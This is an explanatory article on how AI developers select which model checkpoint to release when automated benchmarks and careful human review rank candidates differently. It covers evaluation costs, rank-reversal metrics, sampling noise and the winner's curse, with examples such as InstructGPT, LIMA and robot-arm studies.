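# When careful evaluation and automated benchmarks pick different AI models

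## How developers choose which version of a model to release

A developer building an AI model produces many versions of it, scores them, and usually releases one. In automated evaluation, a program, a test suite or another model scores the outputs, with no person judging them. In careful evaluation, qualified people judge the outputs, with enough time and a written protocol. Developers can usually run automated evaluation on every version, but careful evaluation is slow, so people tend to see only a few. Sometimes the two kinds of evaluation rank different versions first. A rank reversal occurs when they put the same two versions in opposite orders by more than chance explains, and the developer then has to decide which evaluation to rely on.

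### Where the candidates come from

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or another model assigns each answer a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

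Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and any checkpoint or model under consideration for release is a candidate. EleutherAI, a research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, or 2,464 in all, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Pythia is an extreme case because EleutherAI built it for studying how training unfolds, but commercial developers can also produce checkpoints frequently. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint every five hours.

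Other candidates come from separate training runs. A developer may change the mix of data, the reward or the length of training, and compare the result with a baseline. The Open Evals evaluation guidebook calls this an ablation, and advises builders to pick quick tests that need little compute because they will run many of them.

Developers can also make new candidates without further training by averaging the weights of models they already have, so the list of candidates has no natural end. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports several such merges of checkpoints from the end of its training run. A plain average of 13 late checkpoints had the best overall rank across its tests, though no merge beat the team's chosen checkpoint on every test. Small changes in the recipe may matter a good deal. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a 25 to 75 merge of two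 models solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, and a 30 to 70 merge of the same two solved 5, though with only 50 tasks, part of that gap could be luck.

Developers release very few of the checkpoints they produce during training. Each released version needs its own safety tests and servers, and customers who have built a product on one version want its behavior to stay the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document that accompanies the release and reports its tests, describes testing several snapshots during training. Anthropic bases its final judgment of risk on the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Even Cursor, which has a five-hour cycle, replaces each checkpoint with the next instead of offering several at once.

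### The kinds of evaluation and what they cost

The cheapest measure is validation loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. For a text of N tokens (words or word fragments) it is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. The computation needs no answer key and no grader, only one pass through the text, so developers can track it throughout a run. Its weakness is that good prediction and useful behaviour can come apart, particularly in fine-tuning, where the loss measures only how closely a model matches one example answer out of many acceptable ones.

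The next kind of test is a benchmark with an answer key, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct results. For a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Otherwise the model writes an answer and the program checks it against the key or, for computer code, runs tests on it. According to Hugging Face, a run of HELM, a broad benchmark suite that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model.

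Benchmarks for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, have made evaluation more expensive. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829. *Claude Fable 5.1*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists an average cost of $10.85 per task for that model on the firm's index, and the firm's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives $17.79 per task on a benchmark of office work. Repeated runs add to the cost, and they are needed because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each, and Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would cost $320,000. Some of the cost also comes before any model runs. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company Cognition had the maintainers of well-known software projects spend more than 40 hours on each task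 in FrontierCode, its coding benchmark. A program can then apply the standards those maintainers wrote down to any number of candidates, so the experts need to be paid only once.

Many qualities of text can't be checked against an answer key. To measure them, developers train a model on past human ratings to score new text. Researchers call this model a learned metric in machine translation and a reward model in reinforcement learning, where its score serves as the reward. Scoring one answer takes a single pass through the network.

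A judge model does a similar job without special training. It is a general language model instructed to grade an answer or pick the better of two. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes the method as a scalable alternative to human evaluation. The blog post *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (tianpan.co, 2026) puts the price of one judgment at under a third of a cent, about a twentieth of the price on a crowd-work platform. That figure comes from a single blogger and can only hold for short answers. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, grading one attempt costs $66 with a small judge model and about $830 with a stronger one.

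Some developers choose a version solely by a judge model's scores. *PragReST* (2026), a project on training models to grasp implied meaning, selected the checkpoint that scored highest on new questions, using the same judge that had supplied the reward in training. This rule is fixed in advance and leaves no room for favouritism, but any blind spot in the judge affects both training and selection.

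Human judgment first enters the choice through volunteers on public voting sites. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The votes cost developers little, and companies use these sites to test models under code names. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI reported that its new model led the best rival by 31 points on the LMArena site. Under the standard Elo formula, that lead means winning about 54% of direct votes.

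Paid annotators follow instructions, and a developer can decide what they look at. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. At the blog's ratio, a simple crowd label would cost six or seven cents at most. Judging longer work takes more time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared scoring work against a list of criteria with choosing between two pieces of work, and the median time for at least one of these methods was 4.7 minutes.

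Expert review takes far longer still. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupation compare deliverables without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. One comparison on each of its 220 public tasks therefore takes over 220 hours, more than five working weeks for one person. An experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). Release schedules also limit testing time. Some safety testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks.

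Live tests come last. In an A/B test, a company gives a small share of its users the new version, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues reported that, with an updated Composer, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They value such tests because users are harder to simulate than computers. xAI spent two weeks quietly moving users onto early builds of Grok 4.1 and found that people preferred its answers to the previous model's 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons. Each judgment may cost very little money, but a bad candidate worsens users' experience during the test. Neither live tests nor public votes count as careful evaluation in the sense above, because the people reacting have not been asked to check answers thoroughly, and many could not.

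This ordering by cost is approximate. A crowd worker's label costs far less than an agent's attempt at a hard task, and Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites a figure of more than $100,000 for a thorough run of a modern agent suite. But for most of a developer's day-to-day questions, automated grading is still much cheaper.

### The selection funnel

Most developers run automated tests on every candidate, drop the low scorers, and have people evaluate the rest, because expert evaluation takes too long to use on all of them. Evaluating twenty candidates at 220 expert hours each would take 4,400 hours, and newer candidates would exist before the experts finished. Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, says that labs work to improve about 50 priority benchmarks and base every training decision on benchmark scores, including which checkpoint to release. Developers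 still use human comparisons for what benchmarks cannot measure. At Cursor, each new checkpoint must pass the automated test suites before any user sees it. OpenAI tests ChatGPT updates in similar stages, and the organisers of the yearly WMT translation contest use automatic scores to decide which systems people will judge.

There is decent evidence for giving every model a rough test and saving the full test for the leaders, at least when both tests measure the same thing. Perlitz and colleagues, whose work Hugging Face summarises, found that they could cut the computation behind HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models. They used that finding to build Flash-HELM, which tests models in this way. Its rough test is a smaller sample of the full one, whereas human reviewers measure something different from benchmarks. The HELM result therefore doesn't show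 that benchmarks can reliably choose which models should go on to human review.

In an invented example of this danger, a developer has six candidate models and can afford expert review of three. The right-hand column shows the share of comparisons each candidate would win against the model now in use if experts reviewed all six.

| Candidate | Benchmark score | Wins in expert review |
|---|---|---|
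| A | 71.2 | 54% |
| B | 70.8 | 51% |
| C | 70.1 | 57% |
| D | 69.9 | 63% |
| E | 68.0 | 49% |
| F | 66.5 | 45% |

The developer sends A, B and C to the experts, who prefer C, so the developer releases C. D was better than C by six percentage points but missed the cutoff by 0.2 points on the benchmark. The benchmark is still fairly good, since it orders ten of the fifteen possible pairs as the experts would and is right about E and F. It fails near the top, where the candidates are close together and the developer sets the cutoff.

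Chance alone could have decided between C and D. Lambert reports that when the team behind the open model Olmo 3 ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models, the scores on most benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points. A second run might have put D third. More runs would settle the benchmark order, but they would still exclude D if it really does score slightly lower than C. The developer would never learn that this was a mistake, because the experts reviewed only A, B and C. Their review would look successful, since they improved on the benchmark's first choice. Reversals that involve a discarded candidate are not recorded, which makes reversals harder to count.

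Developers who keep several candidates for later tests sometimes release one that did not score highest on the earlier ones. *Paritok-4B* (2026) is a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers scored the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out passages, then tried the remaining candidates on live traffic. They concede that anyone who repeats the scoring will pick the checkpoint from step 2,200, but they released the one from step 2,000, chiefly because it alone passed all four tests on real work. Four tests are limited evidence, and a different four might have favoured another checkpoint. Still, if the developers had tried only the top scorer on live traffic, they would have had no reason to consider step 2,000.

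Developers still need judgment when they have written selection rules. The team that built *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, set its selection rule before its pilot runs, with minimum scores for translation, tool use and safety, but no checkpoint qualified. The team then waived one failed item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma (a Google model), and the checkpoint at step 700 became the finalist. It passed the automatic checks from an earlier test stage. People who read its answers found that some old failures were fixed but new ones had appeared, and the paper's first author then chose which checkpoint to release.

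When a benchmark and a careful review favour different candidate models, the developer needs to know which should decide the release. It also needs to know what the disagreement shows about the benchmark, the reviewers and the candidates, and how often such disagreements occur. Some go unnoticed because the selection process eliminates candidates before anyone reviews them carefully.

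## What counts as a reversal, and how to measure one

A rank reversal is a disagreement between two evaluations that can affect which model a developer chooses. The automated evaluation scores candidate A above candidate B, the careful evaluation scores B above A, and chance would rarely produce either difference. Without the condition about chance, almost any two evaluations would reverse some pair of models, because scores change a little each time someone repeats a test.

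### Level gaps, ties and different questions

Suppose a benchmark scores A at 80% and B at 75%, and experts accept 60% of A's answers and 52% of B's. This is a level gap, because the benchmark scores both models far too high but still ranks A first, as the experts do. The gap matters to a developer who wants to promise customers a success rate, but not to one who only has to pick a model. A benchmark can also be nearly accurate and pick the wrong model. If experts accept 60% of A's answers and 61% of B's, a benchmark that scores them at 61% and 60% is off by only one point for each model but ranks A first. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), which studies how to choose less resource-intensive substitutes for a measure, warns that an estimator with a small bias need not be the best at ranking.

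Two candidates tie when the difference between them is too small to matter. When a test has few questions, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a tie. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead uses equivalence bounds, which researchers fix before they test. For example, a developer might decide that a gap under one point would not affect the release, and then declare a tie only if the whole confidence interval (the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well) lies between −1 and +1. An interval from −4 to +5 would be inconclusive.

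Other disagreements arise because two evaluations measure different skills. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a test of mathematical reasoning, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on Python coding and by 2.7 on school mathematics in several languages. These results are compatible, since a model can reason well about mathematics and write mediocre Python. A developer choosing between the two has to decide which skill the product needs.

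It is harder to decide what counts as a reversal between a benchmark and an expert review, because the benchmark usually covers less. A sensible rule is to count a disagreement as a reversal if the developer relies on both to choose a model for the same job, even when the benchmark is wrong only because it omits something the experts check.

### Measures of agreement

With more than two candidates, the usual approach is to count pairs. Among n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number that both evaluations put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

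pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

Kendall's tau = (C − D) / (C + D) = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, proposed pairwise accuracy for judging automatic measures of translation quality. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, pointed out that pairwise accuracy is tau on a different scale. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and ordering each pair by coin flip would give about 0. In the earlier example of six candidates, the benchmark ordered ten of the fifteen pairs as the experts would, so pairwise accuracy is 0.67 and tau is 0.33.

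Ties need a small correction. If Tₐ pairs tie only in the automated ranking and T_c pairs tie only in the careful one, then

tau = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₐ)(C + D + T_c)).

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this version on a restricted set of model pairs. It includes a pair only if the two models' human ratings are within a chosen distance of each other and the 95% confidence intervals of those ratings do not overlap. This excludes easy comparisons between a strong model and a very weak one, as well as pairs that the human ratings cannot separate. The overlap rule is rather strict because, for two equally precise and independent ratings, it requires a gap about 40% larger than an ordinary significance test would.

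Both measures treat a narrow lead and a crushing one alike. Thompson and colleagues therefore devised soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how sure each evaluation is. For every pair, each evaluation supplies a p-value for the claim that the first model is better. It is near 0 when the evidence strongly favours the first model, near 1 when it strongly favours the second, and 0.5 when the evidence favours neither. If p_c comes from the careful evaluation and pₐ from the automated one,

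soft pairwise accuracy = the average, over all pairs, of 1 − |p_c − pₐ|.

Four invented pairs show the difference:

| Careful p-value | Automated p-value | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

Pairwise accuracy counts the last two rows as equally bad, although only the last is a reversal. In the third row, neither evaluation clearly separates the models. The organisers of the WMT translation contest adopted the soft measure in 2024. This measure is still an average, so a score of 0.9 could come from one complete contradiction in ten pairs or from mild uncertainty in all of them.

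A developer who will release only one model may care more about top-choice agreement, which is 1 if both evaluations put the same candidate first and 0 otherwise. Over many choices, it is the percentage on which they agree. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) applies it to judge models that pick the best of several answers, and treats tau and pairwise agreement as supporting evidence. It mainly tests whether the judge improves on random choice, which would be right 10% of the time with ten candidates.

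Top-choice agreement does not show how much a wrong choice costs. Selection regret does. If q is a candidate's quality under careful evaluation,

selection regret = q(best candidate) − q(chosen candidate).

When the automated evaluation is used only to make a shortlist, the second term becomes the quality of the best candidate on the list. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses this form to measure the risk of choosing training data with small trial models. In the six-candidate example, releasing the benchmark's first choice would have lost 9 percentage points of expert preference. The loss would have been 6 points with a shortlist of three and zero with a shortlist of four, provided the experts then picked correctly. Developers rarely know their regret, because they don't review the candidates they discard.

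### How a high tau can hide a wrong choice

In the next example, both evaluations rank ten candidates in the same order, except for one model that is first in the automated evaluation but fifth in the careful one. The last two columns give two possible sets of results from the careful evaluation, as the percentage of answers that experts accept.

| Careful rank | Automated rank | Accepted, close field | Accepted, spread field |
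|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62.0 | 74 |
| 2 | 3 | 61.8 | 69 |
| 3 | 4 | 61.5 | 66 |
| 4 | 5 | 61.2 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 61.0 | 61 |
| 6 | 6 | 58.0 | 58 |
| 7 | 7 | 55.0 | 55 |
| 8 | 8 | 51.0 | 51 |
| 9 | 9 | 46.0 | 46 |
| 10 | 10 | 40.0 | 40 |

The misplaced model is ranked above four models that should be above it, so 4 of the 45 pairs are wrong and 41 are right. Pairwise accuracy is 0.91 and tau is (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82, which most researchers would call strong agreement, but the model ranked first is still the wrong choice. In the close field, it is one percentage point worse than the best model, which a developer could probably ignore. In the spread field, it is 13 points worse. Tau is the same in both fields because it depends only on order.

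A different automated ranking could also get four pairs wrong by swapping third with fourth, fifth with sixth, seventh with eighth, and ninth with tenth. Its tau would also be 0.82, but it would pick the best model. With more candidates, tau can be even higher when the automated winner is wrong. If there were a hundred candidates, and the automated winner was really tenth but the others were in the correct order, only 9 of 4,950 pairs would be wrong and tau would exceed 0.99.

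Something close to this happened in the 2024 round of TREC, a recurring evaluation of search systems. A judge model and human assessors each graded the passages that 75 systems had retrieved, and tau between the two rankings was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues took this as evidence that the judge model could replace the assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The system ranked first by the judge model was only fifth in the human ranking, and the system ranked first by the assessors was sixth in the judge model's. Among the 15 best systems tau fell to 0.56, so weak entries that any method could spot had raised the overall figure. But the assessors had graded only 27 queries and the results had no error bars, so some of the disagreement at the top could be noise, as Clarke and Dietz concede.

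*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better rankings lead to better choices. It compared six methods that use a written description of a task to predict which of 43 image-and-text models will do best on it. The methods were compared two at a time on 22 tasks. In 43.1% of these comparisons, leaving out ties, the method with the higher tau among the top five models chose the worse model. Kwon and colleagues designed two of the six methods to minimise regret, which biases the comparison somewhat. Even so, a developer choosing between these methods by tau would have done little better than chance.

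Kwon and colleagues also note that a three-point regret means more when all the candidates are within five points of one another than when they span forty. They therefore divide regret by the gap between the best candidate and the weakest non-outlier. This helps when comparing tasks, but the undivided figure is easier to interpret for a single release.

### Sampling noise

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its builders might have written, and a different sample would give different scores. If a model's true accuracy is p and the benchmark has N independent questions, the standard error of the model's score (its typical deviation from p due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/N).

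If two models have true accuracies of 70% and 72%, and each is tested on its own set of 500 questions, their scores have standard errors of 2.05 and 2.01 percentage points. Because the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.01²), or 2.87 points. The true difference of 2 points is 0.70 standard errors, so under a normal approximation the worse model scores higher about 24% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 2,800 questions per model.

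Expert reviews have the same problem, usually with smaller samples. If experts make one comparison on each of 220 tasks, the number in GDPval's public set, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 3.4 points. A candidate would need to win almost 57% of the comparisons for the experts' preference to be clearly more than luck.

Whether a test can identify the best model depends mainly on how far that model leads the runner-up. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables containing text, derives how much test data two independent benchmarks need before they will probably agree on first place. This amount is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between the best model and the second best, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. Getting the whole ranking right depends on the smallest gap anywhere in the list and can take far more data. Noise therefore tends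 to cause mistakes between models of similar quality, where regret is small. A benchmark that consistently rewards the wrong thing can pick a much worse model, and adding questions of the same kind will not help.

**Paired tests.** Most developers give competing models the same questions, and the models tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired test takes advantage of this by working with the difference dᵢ between the two scores on each question i. If d̄ is the average difference over n questions, its standard error is

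√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Suppose A answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and B answers 360. If B alone solves 55 questions and A alone solves 45, the standard error is 2.0 points, and B's 2-point lead could easily be luck. If B alone solves 15 and A alone solves 5, the standard error is 0.9 points, and B's lead is more than twice that. Both cases have the same averages, so someone who saw only the averages could not tell which case applied. With the amount of overlap in the first case, testing both models on the same questions would cut the 24% risk calculated above to about 16%.

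Thompson and colleagues use a paired permutation test, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The test randomly swaps or keeps the labels on the two models' outputs for each item, then recalculates the average difference across all items. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach with repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard method for several measurements on the same items.

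These calculations go wrong if the questions are not independent. The multilingual mathematics test in Miller's example has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250. When Miller grouped related questions, the standard error for an Anthropic model on this test rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and on one reading test it tripled. With such corrections, the apparent conflict between Galleon and Dreadnought disappears. Only Galleon's lead in mathematical reasoning is larger than noise would explain.

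A model's own answers vary too. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run also differ by chance, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that this can change how models rank. In that paper, 1,000 questions from an easy science test predicted which models would do better more reliably than a much larger general-knowledge benchmark, so using more questions does not always help. Published error bars often miss some of these effects. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

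Organisers of evaluations sometimes sort models into significance clusters instead of publishing a strict order. One common procedure starts from the top and gives every model rank 1 until it reaches one that differs significantly from any model already in the cluster. That model starts rank 2, and so on. Thompson and colleagues repeat a known warning that this method can put two indistinguishable models in different clusters. If X, Y and Z come in that order and only X and Z differ significantly, Y gets rank 1 and Z gets rank 2. So if one evaluation puts Y in a higher cluster than Z and another puts Z higher, the pair has not necessarily reversed. Someone who suspects a reversal should test that pair directly.

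### The winner's curse

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours models that were lucky as well as good, so the winner's score is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 70% and each answers its own 500 questions, the best score will be about 73.2% on average. The bias comes from selecting the highest score, since each score on its own is an unbiased estimate.

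*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines the inflation as the expected difference between the top-ranked model's observed score and its true score. For closely matched models, it is roughly δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on how many models are in contention and how strongly their results are correlated. Halving the inflation therefore takes about four times as many tasks.

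To estimate it, they repeatedly draw smaller samples of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on each sample, and measure how much the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale the result down to the full number of tasks. As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the winners on the other half. The correction cut the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73.

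Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two entries tied for first at 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, each of the two came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The method accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so variation in the models' answers would add to the uncertainty.

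The winner's curse can produce an apparent reversal. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of many checkpoints, and experts then find it no better than the runner-up. Its higher benchmark score may have been luck. The developer can check by scoring both checkpoints again on new questions. If the lead disappears, the experts' finding doesn't count as a reversal. The same caution applies when experts pick the best of several models based on a small sample.

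### A test for a documented reversal

A reported reversal can count as evidence about the two evaluations only if both tested the same models for the same intended use. Each must also have found a difference larger than noise could explain, and the two differences must favor opposite models.

Two evaluations compare the same candidates only if the weights, instructions, tools and surrounding software match, not just the product names. For example, three of the seven leading entries in the SWE-bench Verified snapshot ran on Claude 4.5 Opus, and they scored 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. The intended use must also match, because tests of different skills can disagree without either being wrong.

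A reasonable standard for the noise condition is a paired 95% confidence interval that excludes zero on the automated benchmark and an equivalent result in the careful evaluation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) sorted pairs of translation systems in much this way, by whether the automatic and human differences were each significant. For a pair named in advance, this standard produces a false reversal at most about 2.5% of the time. Someone who searches all 45 pairs among ten candidates could, in the worst case, expect to find one false reversal by chance, and should confirm any reversal they find with new data.

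A reversal can also depend on how evaluators turn individual judgments into a ranking. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that the same human votes can produce different orders under different rating formulas. Elo, for example, updates after every vote, so its ratings depend on the order of the votes, whereas the Bradley-Terry method is fitted to all the votes at once. Evaluators should choose the formula before they see the results, and a reversal that appears under only one formula is weak evidence.

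In an invented example of a clear reversal, a company is choosing between two models, P and Q, to draft replies to billing questions. A program checks each model's drafts for 2,000 past questions against the correct amount and next step. P passes 78% and Q passes 74%. P alone passes 240 questions and Q alone passes 160, so the standard error is 1.0 point and P's lead is four times that. Billing staff then compare drafts from the same two models, with the same settings, on 300 new questions. They don't know which model wrote which draft, and they have time to look up each account. They prefer Q's draft 180 times, or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 66%. The reversal doesn't yet establish which evaluation the company should follow.

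In a doubtful case, another company scores ten models on 500 programming puzzles to choose one for writing code. R comes first with 71.0% and S second with 69.6%. The paired standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so R's lead is smaller than one standard error, and the winner's curse has probably inflated it. Software engineers then read 40 pairs of code reviews by the two models and prefer S's review in 22. If each model were equally likely to be preferred, S would win at least 22 of the 40 pairs about 32% of the time. The engineers also judged code reviews, whereas the puzzles were meant to predict how well a model writes code.

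The company has too little data to tell whether R and S are equally good, or whether the two evaluations agree. The engineers would have to make about 385 comparisons for a 55% preference to count as more than noise.

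## Choosing among checkpoints of a single training run

Checkpoints from one training run are often so similar that a small flaw in an evaluation can change which one ranks first. Developers already compute validation loss, the loss on held-out data, during training, so the obvious rule is to keep the checkpoint where it is lowest. When this loss starts to rise, the model has usually begun to memorise its training examples (overfitting). But for models that write answers or control robots, a later checkpoint with a higher loss is sometimes better.

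### Why loss can rise while answers improve

Validation loss depends on how much probability a model gives to a reference text, but users see only the text the model generates. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, only the order of the probabilities affects what users see, while the loss also depends on their size.

Suppose ten held-out questions each have two possible one-word answers, one right and one wrong. An early checkpoint is unsure about all ten questions, while a later one is nearly certain about all ten.

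| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the right word is more probable | 6 (probability 0.60) | 8 (probability 0.98) |
| Questions where the wrong word is more probable | 4 (right word at 0.40) | 2 (right word at 0.01) |
| Validation loss | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The late checkpoint answers two more questions correctly, but its loss is 39% higher. Nearly all of its loss comes from its two mistakes, because each mistake adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the sum, while each correct answer adds only 0.02. The late checkpoint would also average more correct answers than the early one, 7.9 against 5.2, if the model picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

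The early checkpoint is better for some uses. If a user can sample ten answers and keep any correct one, the early checkpoint has a more than 99% chance of producing a correct answer to each of the four questions it tends to get wrong, while the late checkpoint has about a 10% chance on each of its two. Overconfidence also matters in a product that shows users how sure the model is.

Longer answers add two more differences. A checkpoint that consistently uses its own phrasing gives less probability to the reference answer's phrasing. The loss also measures each prediction given the reference answer's earlier words, whereas a model in use continues from its own words, including its mistakes.

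### InstructGPT and LIMA

OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The model was overfitting by validation loss after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's score and people's preference ratings. The team therefore chose its final fine-tuned model by reward-model score on held-out prompts.

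So the team followed a second automated measure over the first, and human ratings supported the second. The reward model was a reasonable substitute for a person. In a separate test, such models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on, while the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The team had also not yet trained the language model to raise the reward model's score, and such training can make the score much less trustworthy. The pattern is probably a rank reversal, but Ouyang and colleagues describe it in one sentence, without scores or error bars for each epoch, so there is too little published evidence to apply the test.

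In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so ranks checkpoints exactly as the loss does. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose during training, and so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers. They then picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

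Some of the rise in perplexity may have been harmless. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the 1,000 training examples, and the team wrote others in a uniform assistant's style, so the model may just have moved away from the way people write on forums. The reading by hand was also a small test. With one comparison on each of 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so the test could rule out a bad checkpoint but not separate two good ones. Crowd workers later compared LIMA with five rival models on 300 prompts, but not with its own rejected checkpoints. LIMA therefore documents a conflict between perplexity and a judge model, but does not show whether careful reviewers would have reversed the order of any two checkpoints.

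### Robots

Robotics offers clearer evidence, because a robot either completes its task or fails. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (known as robomimic), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained six algorithms on recorded demonstrations, most of them by people operating robot arms. In simulation, they tested checkpoints throughout each run. When a model received object positions directly, they trained it for 2,000 epochs and gave it 50 attempts at the task every 50 epochs, for a total of 40 checkpoints and 2,000 attempts per run. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

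Mandlekar and colleagues then compared the best checkpoint with the last one and with the one that had the lowest validation loss. According to Cowling's summary in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), the lowest-loss checkpoint could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best, where 100% worse means the robot never succeeds.

The winner's curse exaggerates this gap, because the best checkpoint is the one with the highest of 40 noisy scores. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the highest score over 50 attempts each would still be about 83%. But that much luck can't explain losing half the successes or more. In the worst cases, validation loss and task success very likely do rank checkpoints differently, although a simulator measured success and no person reviewed the robot's behaviour.

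Cowling made a similar comparison on a real, low-cost robot arm, which had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The arm made 930 attempts using 82 checkpoints from four kinds of control model. Cowling also scored 700 intermediate checkpoints from 70 training runs without running them on the arm. For two kinds of model, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every size of training set, then climbed to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same training, the error in the movements these models produced stayed level when the training set was small and fell by up to 29% when it was larger. These models learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and their loss measures the repair at every level of corruption rather than the quality of the final movement.

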